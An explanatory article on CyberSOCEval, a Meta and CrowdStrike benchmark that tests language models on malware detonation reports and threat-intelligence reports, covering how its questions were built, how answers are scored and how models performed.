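# CyberSOCEval: a benchmark of language models on security operations work

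## What security operations centers do and what the benchmark tests

CyberSOCEval is a public benchmark, or standard test, of how well large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle two kinds of computer security work. Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released it in September 2025. In one half of the test, a model reads a log of what a piece of malware (software written to do harm) did on a computer. In the other half, it reads a report about attackers and their methods. In both halves, it then answers multiple-choice questions about what it read.

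A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a SOC's role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past an organization's other controls, as UKAuthority reported in *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres*. There are thousands of SOCs and no two have quite the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American nonprofit MITRE. Still, the path of one suspicious file can illustrate how a SOC typically works.

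### One suspicious file, from alert to decision

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives a made-up example of a Windows program named invoice_scanner.exe. Suppose that someone in an accounts department received it by email and opened it.

The SOC first learns of this from an alert. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a blog post by David S for the NCSC, describes the usual tool, a security information and event management (SIEM) system. It collects logs from across the organization, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. In this case, a rule might trigger an alert because the Windows command prompt started an unknown program, which then started rundll32.exe, a legitimate Windows component that attackers often misuse.

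An analyst now has to decide how urgent the alert is and whether it is a false alarm. The analyst can't tell from the file's name alone, since an accounts department may well use a program that scans invoices. This sorting of alerts is called triage, and CREST, an industry body for security firms, lists it as one of a SOC's primary functions in its *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022). Analysts have little time for it. MITRE warns that most organizations generate more data than a SOC can process, and that there are too few trained people to hire.

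So the analyst sends a copy to a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the file and records its behavior. This is called detonating the file, and the resulting structured log is a detonation report. CrowdStrike sells a sandbox called Falcon Sandbox. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Sandbox FAQ*, the same technology powers Hybrid Analysis, a separate service where a guest can submit up to 30 files a month.

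In the example, the detonation report lists the chain of programs that started one another, from the command prompt through invoice_scanner.exe and rundll32.exe to another Windows component. The malware contacted two outside addresses, wrote a temporary file, dropped a malicious DLL (a library of code for other programs to load) and ran a command encoded so that it can't be read at a glance. Real reports also include an overall threat score, a list of indicators classed as malicious, suspicious or informative, changes to Windows settings and, if CrowdStrike can identify the attacker, the attacker's name, according to CrowdStrike's *How to Leverage Falcon Sandbox Analysis*. Deason and colleagues found that the reports often approached or exceeded 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which in ordinary prose would fill a novel.

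The example report also carries three codes, T1059.003, T1112 and T1055.001, from MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a globally accessible knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real observations. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as staying on a machine after a restart, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For ordinary business systems, the October version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. T1059.003 means running commands through the Windows command prompt. T1112 means changing the Windows registry, a database of settings, in this case so that the malware restarts by itself. T1055.001 means inserting code into another running program. The codes give analysts in different organizations a shared way to name attackers' behavior.

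Once the analyst knows how the program behaves, they can look for an attacker known to work this way. They usually consult a threat intelligence report, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a prose document about attackers, their methods, and the systems and information they target. One such report might link an address that invoice_scanner.exe contacted to a gang that encrypts its victims' files for ransom. The analyst would then know roughly what to expect next and what else to search for. MITRE recommends linking activity to a likely adversary for defensive purposes without waiting for certainty about who is behind the attack. It adds that intelligence becomes useful only when combined with knowledge of the organization's own technology and business.

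The analyst then decides whether the program is malware. If it is harmless, the analyst closes the alert. If it is malware, the SOC has to contain it, for instance by cutting the computer off from the network, and then work out how it got in and what it affected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC* also describes SOCs as helping to restore systems and data and to improve detection afterward. Much of this work depends on facts that aren't in any log, such as whether the computer belongs to an intern or runs the payroll.

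Few SOCs do all of this themselves. Specialist teams outside the SOC often handle detailed malware analysis, as Deason and colleagues acknowledge. MITRE lists it among the functions to add once incident response is mature, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security mentions that organizations outsource it. An LLM that could read a detonation report reliably would therefore be most useful to the many teams without a malware specialist.

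### What CyberSOCEval contains

The benchmark tests two steps in this sequence with multiple-choice questions, which can have more than one correct option. In the malware-analysis part, a model answers 609 questions about Falcon Sandbox detonation reports on real Windows malware. In the threat-intelligence part, it answers 588 questions about 45 published reports, which it receives as one image per page. These include questions about which industries the attackers target and which ATT&CK techniques they used. LLMs drafted most of the benchmark's questions, and security experts checked them.

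In one sample question for invoice_scanner.exe, Deason and colleagues ask which Windows function call most strongly indicates the technique T1055.001. The correct answer is a call that starts a thread inside another process, and the other options are calls that set a registry value, open a web address and read a file. The benchmark's actual questions come with a full detonation report and usually have more options.

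The model does not have to notice the file, choose what to investigate or decide what to do about it. SentinelOne competes with CrowdStrike, but its description of the format in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* as "Defender Tasks Turned into Exams" is fair. CrowdStrike (2025) announced on September 15 that CyberSOCEval covers "critical security workflows such as incident response, malware analysis, and threat analysis comprehension", but Deason and colleagues list incident response and triage under future work. They explain that the right priorities differ between organizations and that it is hard to give a model a realistic account of a business. The omission is reasonable, but it leaves out the tasks that occupy most SOC analysts for most of the day.

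The paper has the same date as the announcement and was revised on November 6, 2025. Of its 23 authors, ten worked at Meta and thirteen at CrowdStrike. Broadly, Meta brought the testing framework, and CrowdStrike brought the sandbox and its knowledge of attackers.

That framework is CyberSecEval, a series of security benchmarks for LLMs that had reached its fourth version. The earlier versions mainly tested for risks that models pose. Meta's documentation still lists many such tests, including ones that measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack on request, how often it writes insecure code, whether instructions hidden in a text can hijack it, and how well it deceives people by email. CyberSecEval 4 put more weight on defense. Besides CyberSOCEval, it includes AutoPatchBench, in which an AI system must repair flaws in real programs. Meta chose 136 flaws for it, all found by fuzzing,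 which feeds a program large amounts of semi-random input until it crashes.

Anyone can run CyberSOCEval. The code is in Meta's PurpleLlama repository on GitHub, and the data is in a CrowdStrike repository named CyberSOCEval_data, according to the setup instructions in Meta's *Malware Analysis*. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* includes a second public version with the same 609 and 588 questions. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

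### The gap among earlier benchmarks

Deason and colleagues justify a new benchmark by reviewing those that existed in 2024 and 2025. They say some researchers had tested SOC work without releasing their tests, while others had published tests of something slightly different.

The security firm Sophos came closest to testing LLMs on daily SOC work. In 2024 it tested them on turning plain-English questions into SIEM searches, summarizing incidents from raw data, and rating incident severity. It published the results but not the tests, so no one else could run them on newer models. In a 2024 thesis, Openime Oniagbi studied LLM agents as helpers for first-line triage in an artificial lab. The agents sped up triage and reduced analysts' mental load, and they worked better as assistants than on their own. The thesis did not include an open test either.

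The open benchmarks on threat intelligence used only text. CTIBench has multiple-choice questions on security knowledge, along with tasks on the causes of software flaws, their severity and the likely author of an attack. One of its questions, reproduced by Stanford AIMS Lab, asks which of four mitigation strategies aims to create an allowlist for valid input. A model needs some security knowledge to answer it, but doesn't have to read a report. SEvenLLM has about 1,300 test items, in English and Chinese, on analyzing threats and incidents. CyberMetric is broader still, with thousands of questions drawn from standards and similar documents, and resembles a written exam in general security knowledge.

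Earlier benchmarks seem to have left a real gap in malware analysis, since Deason and colleagues knew of none that asked models to interpret detonation reports. The case for the threat-intelligence half is weaker. Its stated advance over CTIBench and SEvenLLM is that models see whole reports, with tables and diagrams, and have to reason further from them. But Deason and colleagues concede that only a small number of their questions depend on a chart or picture. The remaining advance is that models must draw conclusions from a long document, which is closer to an analyst's job than recalling a definition.

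### Design criteria, intended uses and interests

Deason and colleagues set three criteria for the benchmark: high scores should translate into real efficiency gains, scoring should be fully automatic, and there should be enough questions to reliably detect moderate differences between models.

CyberSOCEval uses multiple-choice questions so that a program can score answers by comparing letters. A program can test repaired software by running it, as AutoPatchBench does, but it can't check a paragraph of analysis that way. The authors accept some loss of realism to get results that others can repeat and interpret.

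If a model gets 30% of 609 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way. With 50 questions, it would be nearly 13 points. So the benchmark can separate a clearly better model from a worse one, but a gap of two or three points may be luck.

The paper's experiments measure only how models answer questions. Evidence that high-scoring models make a SOC more efficient would have to come from people at work, and the authors warn against treating a score as a forecast of performance in a particular SOC.

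CyberSOCEval is meant to give developers of AI models a target, on the theory that companies improve what they can measure, and to help security teams choose between models. The published scores are now dated for choosing a model. They cover models from 2025 and earlier, and even GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out too late for the paper, so a buyer today would have to run the test again. CrowdStrike has also become more guarded about public benchmarks. In its August blog post *Benchmaxxing* (2026), the company still cites CyberSOCEval as a contribution to shared understanding, but it tells organizations that private tests on their own data and systems are the most meaningful measure.

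Both makers have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells products to SOCs, including the sandbox that produced the benchmark's logs, and now offers a Malware Analysis Agent, an AI tool for much the same work as the first half of the test. Meta's models were tested alongside models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Meta's Llama models also drafted questions, which could inflate Meta's scores, as Deason and colleagues point out. None of this shows that the results are skewed, and outsiders can look for errors because the code and data are public. A group at Microsoft found a bug in the malware half within weeks of the release.

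## How the questions were made

In both halves of the benchmark, LLMs drafted questions about real security documents and experts corrected the drafts. For the malware half, Deason and colleagues first had to produce the documents by running malware in a sandbox.

### From malware sample to exam question

The authors chose publicly available malware that targets businesses using Windows, based on how common it was. The samples fall into five categories:

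- Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key.
- Infostealers collect passwords, financial details and other sensitive data, for instance by recording keystrokes.
- Remote access trojans give an attacker lasting control of a computer from a distance. The samples in this category all belong to one family, called Remcos.
- EDR/AV killers disable antivirus programs and endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which watch a computer for suspicious behavior.
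- "UM unhooking" malware tampers with the hooks that security software uses to monitor other programs, so that the software no longer sees what they do.

The authors ran these samples in Falcon Sandbox on a 32-bit version of Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. Malware built only for 64-bit Windows can't run there.

Llama 3.2 90B then wrote the questions. Its instructions were to act as a SOC expert with over 15 years of experience and write a hard question for job candidates. It received a detonation report and one of eight topics, such as risk assessment or certificate analysis (checking the digital signature that vouches for a program's publisher). Each topic came with a definition and examples of good and bad questions. For most topics, Llama also received a list of the Windows functions the malware had called. Each question needed around six options, any number of which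 could be correct, and an explanation of the answer.

Software handled the first round of quality control. If an LLM judged a topic irrelevant to a report, the program skipped it. The program also rejected drafts that had more than eight options, no correct option or long-winded options, and tried up to three times to get an acceptable one. Another LLM step checked whether each question and answer were valid. The finished questions have up to ten options, so either someone added options later or some questions came from a different version of the program.

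Finally, security experts reviewed every question and answer and edited them where necessary. When the reviewers saw recurring problems, the team changed the program and generated new questions, until the output reached a target quality that Deason and colleagues don't specify.

The logs are limited to Windows and to malware that arrives as a file. Many attackers log in with a stolen password and type commands. Deason and colleagues argue that most events leave the same traces either way, since a program can run the commands a person would type, and a web request from a program can replace a manual download. This is plausible for individual log entries. But a fileless attack may consist entirely of legitimate tools used in slightly odd ways, with no suspicious program to start from, and they did not test whether models do equally well on such logs. They also acknowledge that their logs may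 not cover the theft of intellectual property or access to sensitive systems, and they hope to add fileless attacks, Linux and mobile devices.

### Reading the made-up example

The made-up log for invoice_scanner.exe is much shorter than a real one, but it shows the kind of data a model has to read. An experienced analyst would probably notice the last step in its chain of programs, where rundll32.exe starts the Windows component svchost.exe. Windows normally starts svchost.exe through its service manager, so a copy started by rundll32.exe suggests that malware is using a trusted name to avoid detection.

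In one of the four sample questions, the malware has contacted an address on port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web traffic. The question is how an analyst should first check whether the address belongs to the attackers' command-and-control servers, which they use to direct infected computers. The options are to look up which domain names have pointed to the address, examine the computer's memory, review the firewall's list of permitted connections, or look at the sandbox's screenshots. The first is the sensible choice because it is quick and may connect the address to domains already known to be malicious.

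A good security student could answer this without reading the log. Another sample question includes the fact that the malware survives restarts by changing the registry, and the model has to choose the control that would best prevent this. The real questions may depend more on the log, because the authors told Llama that the correct options must follow from the report. But the paper doesn't describe a trial in which models answered the questions without the log. Such a trial would have taken little effort and would have shown how much of a model's score comes from general knowledge.

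### The sandbox's own conclusions

A model taking the test starts from evidence that has already been analyzed. Besides the threat score and ATT&CK codes, the detonation report contains the sandbox's verdict on the file, the malware family's name, antivirus detections, and the signatures (known patterns of suspicious behavior) that the file matched.

The model therefore doesn't have to work out that the file is malicious, or that a certain sequence of function calls amounts to process injection. Deason and colleagues describe the malware half as a test of precision and recall in identifying malicious activity, and they stress that analysts need few false alarms. But every file in this half is malware, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm over a harmless program.

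The model still has to find the relevant entries in a very long log, relate the sandbox's labels to what the program did, and add background knowledge. Providing the labels is realistic, since an analyst who uses Falcon Sandbox sees them too. But it makes the questions a weaker test of how a model would perform if the sandbox missed something, as it may when malware is new or does nothing malicious while being observed.

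Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SecLog-Bench*, tested something closer to that situation. They simulated 29 attack scenarios and recorded computer activity, application logs and network traffic. They gave models 216 excerpts and asked whether the attack in each had reached the stage of preparation, execution or visible result, or whether the evidence was insufficient to tell. The researchers had already selected evidence related to the attack and linked the different logs, but withheld the stage labels.

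They tested eight models in May and June 2026. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right label 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the evidence was insufficient, every model named a stage at least half the time. Models could also choose the right label through bad reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once correctly answered "execution" but treated the start of new processes as proof that the attacker's commands had run, although no such commands were visible.

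These scores aren't comparable with CyberSOCEval's, because the logs, questions and models all differ. But they suggest that inferring what happened from unlabeled logs is itself hard, and CyberSOCEval tests that skill less.

### Cutting the reports down

A whole detonation report was too long for some models, so Deason and colleagues tested whether models needed all of it. They removed most fields and kept those they considered important, including the verdict, the threat score, the processes, the signatures and the ATT&CK labels. They also cut each signature's description to 50 characters and replaced long file fingerprints with shorter ones. This sometimes destroyed information, for instance when a description listed several commands. The list of retained fields has no separate entry for the addresses the malware contacted, although some may remain in other fields.

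Most models scored a couple of percentage points higher with the full report than with the shortened one, but the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Deason and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on part of the log, so an organization with limited computing power could filter its logs first. They also take it as a good sign that the extra material did not distract the models.

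A simpler explanation is that Llama may not have been given the removed fields when it wrote the questions. The published code for generating questions filters each report before it reaches Llama, but the paper doesn't say whether this filter removed the same fields as the one in the experiment. If it did, Llama could hardly have written questions about those fields, and removing them again before the test should change little. An analyst with a different question might still need them.

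The result doesn't rule out a small effect from shortening the reports, since a two-point gap is within the margin of error and most of the models did slightly better with the full report. Still, the experiment is good enough for its practical purpose of letting models with less capacity take the test. Meta recommends the shortened reports for models that can't handle 128,000 tokens. Anyone comparing scores should check which version each model received.

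### Questions about threat-intelligence reports

The 45 reports in the other half came from CrowdStrike and three US government sources: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Deason and colleagues looked for reports with at least medium technical depth and a variety of attackers and techniques. Some reports analyze a long-running campaign by a skilled group of attackers, while others analyze a piece of malware or warn of a vulnerability.

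Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.2 90B wrote the questions. Unlike the models being tested, they worked mostly from extracted text instead of page images.

For category-based questions, the researchers listed security topics, such as the stages of an attack in the Cyber Kill Chain, which run from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. An LLM expanded the list to suit the report, then wrote a question with four to six options for each topic. Finding the correct answer had to take several steps of reasoning, and the answer could not appear directly in the report. In a separate prompt, the researchers told an LLM to reject any question that failed either requirement.

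For relationship-based questions, an LLM first went through the report page by page and wrote down chains of connected facts, such as a group using a piece of malware that exploits a vulnerability. An LLM then received up to 300 chains at once and wrote six questions, each with five options. Every question had to span at least three links and require security expertise. The paper gives the pattern "How does MalwareX's use of VulnerabilityY impact IndustryZ?" Finally, an LLM approved, improved or replaced each question.

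The relationship-based method is more interesting because the model under test gets the report without the chains. If the malware appears on page 3 and the industry on page 11, the model has to connect them itself. A category-based question may need only one passage and some background knowledge.

Relationship-based questions can have debatable answers because their prompt asked for professional judgment, including nuanced decisions about priorities, on which two experts may reasonably differ. A question counts as correct only if the model picks every right option and no wrong one, so a single debatable option can change the result. Deason and colleagues left out another task, in which models would have extracted the entities in a report and mapped how they relate, partly because the correct mapping was subjective.

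According to Meta's *Threat Intelligence Reasoning*, the instructions for running this half of the benchmark, a script downloads the reports as public PDFs from government websites and CrowdStrike's repository. Models may therefore also have seen them during training, a possibility Deason and colleagues don't discuss. This is probably less serious than in a test of memory, since every model is given the report. However, a model that has read other accounts of the same attackers may find the unstated connections easier to guess.

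The larger risk is that models trained after September 2025, when the questions and answers became public, may have memorized some of them. This can't explain the scores in the paper, because the models it tested came out before the benchmark. A high score from a late-2026 model would be more convincing if the model also did well on unpublished questions.

### Images against text

Deason and colleagues also gave six models the threat-intelligence reports as page images, extracted text, or both. All six scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher with text than with images. Adding the images to the text made little difference and sometimes lowered the score slightly.

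CyberSOCEval gives two reasons for the gap between the text and image scores. One is that the models were worse at reasoning about words they had to read from a picture. The other is that the benchmark favors text, since most of the reports' content is text and LLMs wrote most of the questions from it. For these questions, the images add a reading task but little useful information. The paper's main threat-intelligence scores come from the image version, so they probably understate what the same models could do in a SOC that feeds them text.

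To test whether models could use pictures, the authors wrote a small number of questions by hand whose answers depend entirely on a chart or graphic. One question is how the attackers first got in, according to a CrowdStrike report on a Mac version of the ChromeLoader malware. The answer depends on the report's screenshot of a tweet with malicious QR codes. All six models answered correctly when given images of the pages, but only OpenAI's o3 did when given text alone, perhaps by a lucky guess or by inferring the answer from the rest of the report.

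When the models received both text and images, only o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. The other three had answered correctly from the images alone but got it wrong when they also received the text. Deason and colleagues suggest that models may rely too heavily on text when they have both. That fits the overall scores, but a single question can't establish it, and the paper has too few questions of this kind to measure how well models read diagrams. The authors plan to add questions that require text and pictures together.

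### Llama as examiner and the missing appendix

Deason and colleagues used only Meta's Llama models to write the questions, to comply with other companies' terms of use. This could give Meta's models an advantage in the test. They say they tried to limit the bias through complex generation procedures and extensive human editing.

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias in other subjects. The researchers had seven LLMs write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then compared each model's score on its own benchmark with its score on a human-made one. To allow for differences in difficulty, they expressed each score relative to the average of all seven models. Models generally did better on their own questions, by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. If the average score were 30%, the advantage would be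 two or three percentage points.

Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the mistake counts as correct. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the choice of questions and the style of writing.

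Expert review should remove many wrong answer keys, which makes the paper's reply fairly strong. It would do less about Llama's choice of questions. Any remaining advantage would mostly help Meta's models, so it matters less when comparing, say, OpenAI's models with Google's.

All of this depends on the quality of the expert review, and wrong answers do get into security benchmarks. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight benchmarks, not including CyberSOCEval. They selected questions where most models disagreed with the official answer, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It flagged the official answer as wrong in 238 cases. Because the audit targeted suspicious questions, this share isn't an error rate for whole benchmarks. A similar audit of CyberSOCEval would be useful.

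Deason and colleagues say in their introduction that the appendix describes their protocol for manual review, but none of the seven appendices in the November 2025 revision contains it. Readers therefore can't tell how many experts saw each question, how often they disagreed or how many of Llama's answers they had to change. The appendices include code for generating the questions, but part of it can't be exactly what the researchers ran, because the listing for category-based questions prepares a prompt to check a question and then sends an earlier prompt instead.

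The paper also lacks the power analysis promised in its introduction, which would calculate how small a difference between models the benchmark can reliably detect. It is missing even though detecting moderate differences was one of the benchmark's three design criteria. The appendices instead contain charts with 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each model's score but not how large a gap between two models must be to be meaningful.

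## How answers are scored and how models did

CyberSOCEval's main measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which a model picks every correct option and no wrong one. By this measure, the models tested scored 23–34% on malware analysis and 43–53% on threat intelligence. They included o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now well over a year old. Individual models' scores appear only in the paper's charts.

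A second measure, the Jaccard score, gives partial credit. For each question, it is the number of options that are both chosen and correct, divided by the number that are chosen, correct or both. If the correct options are A, C and D and a model chooses only A and C, its exact-match score is 0 but its Jaccard score is 2/3. If it chooses A, C, D and E, its exact-match score is still 0 and its Jaccard score is 3/4.

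Meta's software separately counts answers from which it can't extract any letters. Deason and colleagues adjusted the instructions for models that often gave such answers, so the scores should mostly reflect which options the models chose rather than how they formatted their answers.

### What a guesser would score

A score of 30% is far above what random guessing would get. Deason and colleagues imagine a guesser who first picks at random how many options to choose, then picks that many at random. If a question has n options and K of them are correct, the guesser picks the right number with probability 1/n. There are C(n, K) ways to choose K options from n, and only one is right, so the chance of an exact match is 1/(n × C(n, K)).

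For malware, CyberSOCEval assumes nine options per question. If one option is correct, the guesser succeeds 1 time in 81. If two are correct, there are 36 possible pairs, so the guesser succeeds 1 time in 324. About 39% of the malware questions have one correct option, 23% have two, 17% have three and the rest have more. Over this mix, the guesser would get an average of 0.63% of questions right. The same calculation with six options gives 1.7% for threat intelligence.

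A simpler strategy, always choosing one option at random, does better. It would score 4.3% on malware and 5.7% on threat intelligence, where 201 of the 588 questions have a single correct option and the guesser would get a sixth of those right. For threat intelligence, CyberSOCEval gives 2.9% as the upper figure, which comes from always choosing two options, the most common number of correct answers. All these figures are approximate because the number of options varies.

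The models clearly did better than random guessing, but a model could do that without reading the report, by using general knowledge to rule out implausible options. The paper gives no comparison scores for models answering without the report.

A model that doesn't know the answers can score higher on Jaccard than on exact match. Under the same assumptions, choosing every option on every question would give a Jaccard score of about 26% on malware and 32% on threat intelligence, with almost no exact matches.

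### How strict exact match is

Exact match gives lower scores on questions with more options, even when a model is equally accurate on each option. If a model judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 39% of nine-option questions right (0.9^9) and 53% of six-option questions (0.9^6).

Under this assumption, the malware scores of 23–34% correspond to judging 85–89% of individual options correctly, and the threat-intelligence scores of 43–53% correspond to nearly the same accuracy, 87–90%. The judgments aren't actually independent, since a model that misreads a log will probably get several options wrong. Still, part of the gap between the two halves may come from the number of options, so it would be rash to conclude that models are much worse at malware analysis. An accuracy of 85% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most options are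 wrong and a model that rejected every one would judge 74% of the malware options correctly.

By the same arithmetic, two experts who agreed on 95% of options would give identical answers to only 63% of nine-option questions. Deason and colleagues conclude that models are far from saturating the benchmark, or reaching the highest achievable score. But they report no human score, so it is unclear what that maximum is or whether a typical analyst would beat the models.

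### The bug and the corrected scores

The first version of the paper, dated September 15, 2025, gave the malware range as 15–28%. Microsoft's security AI evaluation group then found a bug in the code, according to the revised paper's acknowledgements. The November 6 revision raised the malware range to 23–34% and left the threat-intelligence range unchanged.

The bottom of the malware range rose by eight points and the top by six. The confidence intervals in the first version didn't account for this kind of change, because they cover only the chance variation in which questions a test includes.

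The old range still appears in a Cyber Security News article about the benchmark's release and in SentinelOne's critique, which puts the malware scores in the "teens to high-20s". SentinelOne's broader point holds even with the corrected scores, since the models got most malware questions wrong. But the old range can mislead anyone judging a newer model, because a score of 30% would seem to beat every model in the paper when it actually falls inside the corrected range.

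### Which differences are larger than chance

The 95% margin of error for a score p on N questions is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). This is between 3.3 and 3.8 points either way for the corrected malware scores and about 4 points for threat intelligence.

Telling two models apart takes a larger gap because both scores are uncertain. If we treat the scores as separate samples, that gap is about 5 points on malware and 6 on threat intelligence. The best models clearly beat the worst, by 11 points on malware and 10 on threat intelligence. But several models fall within each range, so those next to each other in the ranking may well be equally good.

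A paired comparison can detect smaller differences, since all the models answer the same questions. It counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If model A alone gets 60 malware questions right and model B alone gets 40, A leads by 20 questions, or 3.3 points, which is just enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the numbers were 150 and 130, the lead would be the same size but could easily be due to chance. The paper's charts show only a separate interval for each model, so a buyer choosing between two similar models would need the individual answers to make this comparison.

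The intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow. The 588 threat-intelligence questions come from only 45 reports, about 13 per report, and misreading one report may cause a model to get several questions wrong. A new set of reports could change the scores by more than the calculated intervals.

Scores on smaller groups of questions are even less reliable. Deason and colleagues also chart the malware scores by type of malware, topic and difficulty. If the questions were spread evenly over the five types of malware, each type would have about 120, and the margin of error would be about 8 points. These charts may suggest weaknesses to investigate, but they are a poor basis for saying that a model is better at ransomware than at infostealers. Deason and colleagues promised a statistical analysis of the smallest differences the benchmark can detect but left it out, although SentinelOne credits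 the benchmark with having one.

### Do larger and newer models do better?

Deason and colleagues report that larger and newer models tended to score higher, which they take as confirmation of scaling laws. These are formulas that relate how well a model predicts text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The tendency is plausible, but confirming a scaling law would take models that differ in size and little else. The paper's models come from five companies, some of which don't disclose model sizes, and the newer models also differ from older ones in their data and training methods.

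A later experiment comes closer. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) introduced CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models that IBM trained on security questions with step-by-step answers. They tested three of these models on the threat-intelligence half, alongside general-purpose Qwen3 models of the same sizes. They also reran GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models with identical prompts. They skipped the malware half because they had trained CyberPal on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, and even a shortened detonation report has about 32,000.

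The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Exact match | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| CyberPal 2.0, 4 billion | 19.4% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| CyberPal 2.0, 8 billion | 38.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 43.5% | 63.1% |
| CyberPal 2.0, 14 billion | 45.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.3% | 69.9% |
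| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 73.2% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original paper's because the Qwen3 models read only text. The paper's main scores come from page images, which lowered results.

The larger Qwen3 models scored higher, but almost all of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and even that jump may have little to do with security. Choosing one option at random on every question would give a Jaccard score of about 17%, and the smallest Qwen3 model got only 10%, so it probably often failed to give an answer that the software could read. Between 8 and 14 billion parameters, exact match rose by less than a point. Llama 4 Maverick beat the smaller Llama 4 Scout by 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Size seems to help, but these results are too uneven to show a scaling law.

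### The puzzle of reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, brought large gains in math and coding. Deason and colleagues were surprised to see no similar gain on CyberSOCEval when they compared reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with the others. They suggest that models may need more training on security data and on examples of security reasoning. SentinelOne goes further, taking the result as evidence that general reasoning differs from security reasoning.

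CyberPal 2.0 is a partial test of the authors' suggestion, since it received this kind of training. Compared with Qwen3, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 4 points lower on exact match and its 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance. Their Jaccard scores were 7 and 5 points higher. The training seems to have brought the models' answers closer to the right set of options without making them fully correct more often. On other security benchmarks, the same training brought average gains of 7–14%.

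Levi and colleagues say that CyberPal narrowed the gap to much larger models to roughly 4% on average. This matches the Jaccard scores of the 14-billion-parameter model. On exact match, that model trails GPT-4o and the two Llama models by nearly 8 points on average. The comparison with Qwen3 doesn't isolate the effect of security training, because IBM started from Qwen3's base models, which had not yet had Qwen's own training in following instructions and reasoning.

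The original experiment was also poorly suited to measuring the effect of reasoning. Deason and colleagues left all settings at the developers' defaults, including the amount of reasoning. They compared reasoning models with other models that differed in many ways besides reasoning. With only a few models, one weak reasoning model could hide a real benefit. A better test would run the same model on the same questions with different amounts of reasoning.

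Long thinking may help less on these questions than on math problems. A math problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, and a model can check its own steps. The answer to a question about a detonation report may depend on one entry in a long log or on what a Windows function does. More thinking helps little if the model has overlooked the entry or never learned what the function does.

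Strict scoring could also hide an improvement. If a reasoning model finds a correct option that another model missed but adds a wrong one, both answers score zero. Strict scoring can also magnify gains, though. In the earlier illustration, raising accuracy on individual options from 85% to 90% would raise the malware score from 23% to 39%. So this explanation works only if reasoning models make particular kinds of mistakes, such as choosing too many options.

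Ambiguous answer keys would shrink the differences between models' scores, because reasoning can't reliably predict an arbitrary key. But they would have to be very common to hide a large gap. If a fifth of the questions were unanswerable for this reason, a true gap of 10 points would still appear as 8.

The lack of security training may partly explain the finding, but the design of the comparison alone justifies caution. The finding covers only a few reasoning models from 2025 at their default settings, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general and even weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

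### Scores of newer models

Inspect Evals published results for five newer models from a run on April 11, 2026. To save money, the run used only 14 malware questions and 13 threat-intelligence questions. On malware, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got three questions right (21%), and GPT-5 mini got four (29%). On threat intelligence, scores ranged from six right for GPT-5.1 (46%) to nine for GPT-5 mini (69%).

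The margins of error are more than 20 points either way, so these results don't show that models had stopped improving or that GPT-5 mini was the best of the five. A model that would get 40% on the full malware test has about a one-in-eight chance of getting three or fewer of 14 questions right. Inspect Evals describes the run as a check that its version of the benchmark works, and advises against treating the results as a leaderboard.

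The choice of measure made a large difference in this run. The five models' Jaccard scores on malware were between 56% and 62%, two to three times their exact-match scores on the same questions, so many of their wrong answers were partly right.

Inspect Evals estimated that running its full CyberSecEval 4 suite, which includes CyberSOCEval among other tests, would cost between $29 and $213 per model. That is cheap for an AI company or a large security team, but as of December 2026, no current frontier model appears to have a published score on the full set of questions.

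## What the scores say about AI's usefulness to defenders

Organizations can't use CyberSOCEval to "validate performance under pressure and prove operational readiness", although CrowdStrike told them they could when it announced the benchmark. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about finished logs and reports. It doesn't put a model under pressure or require it to respond to an incident, and the paper itself warns against treating scores as forecasts.

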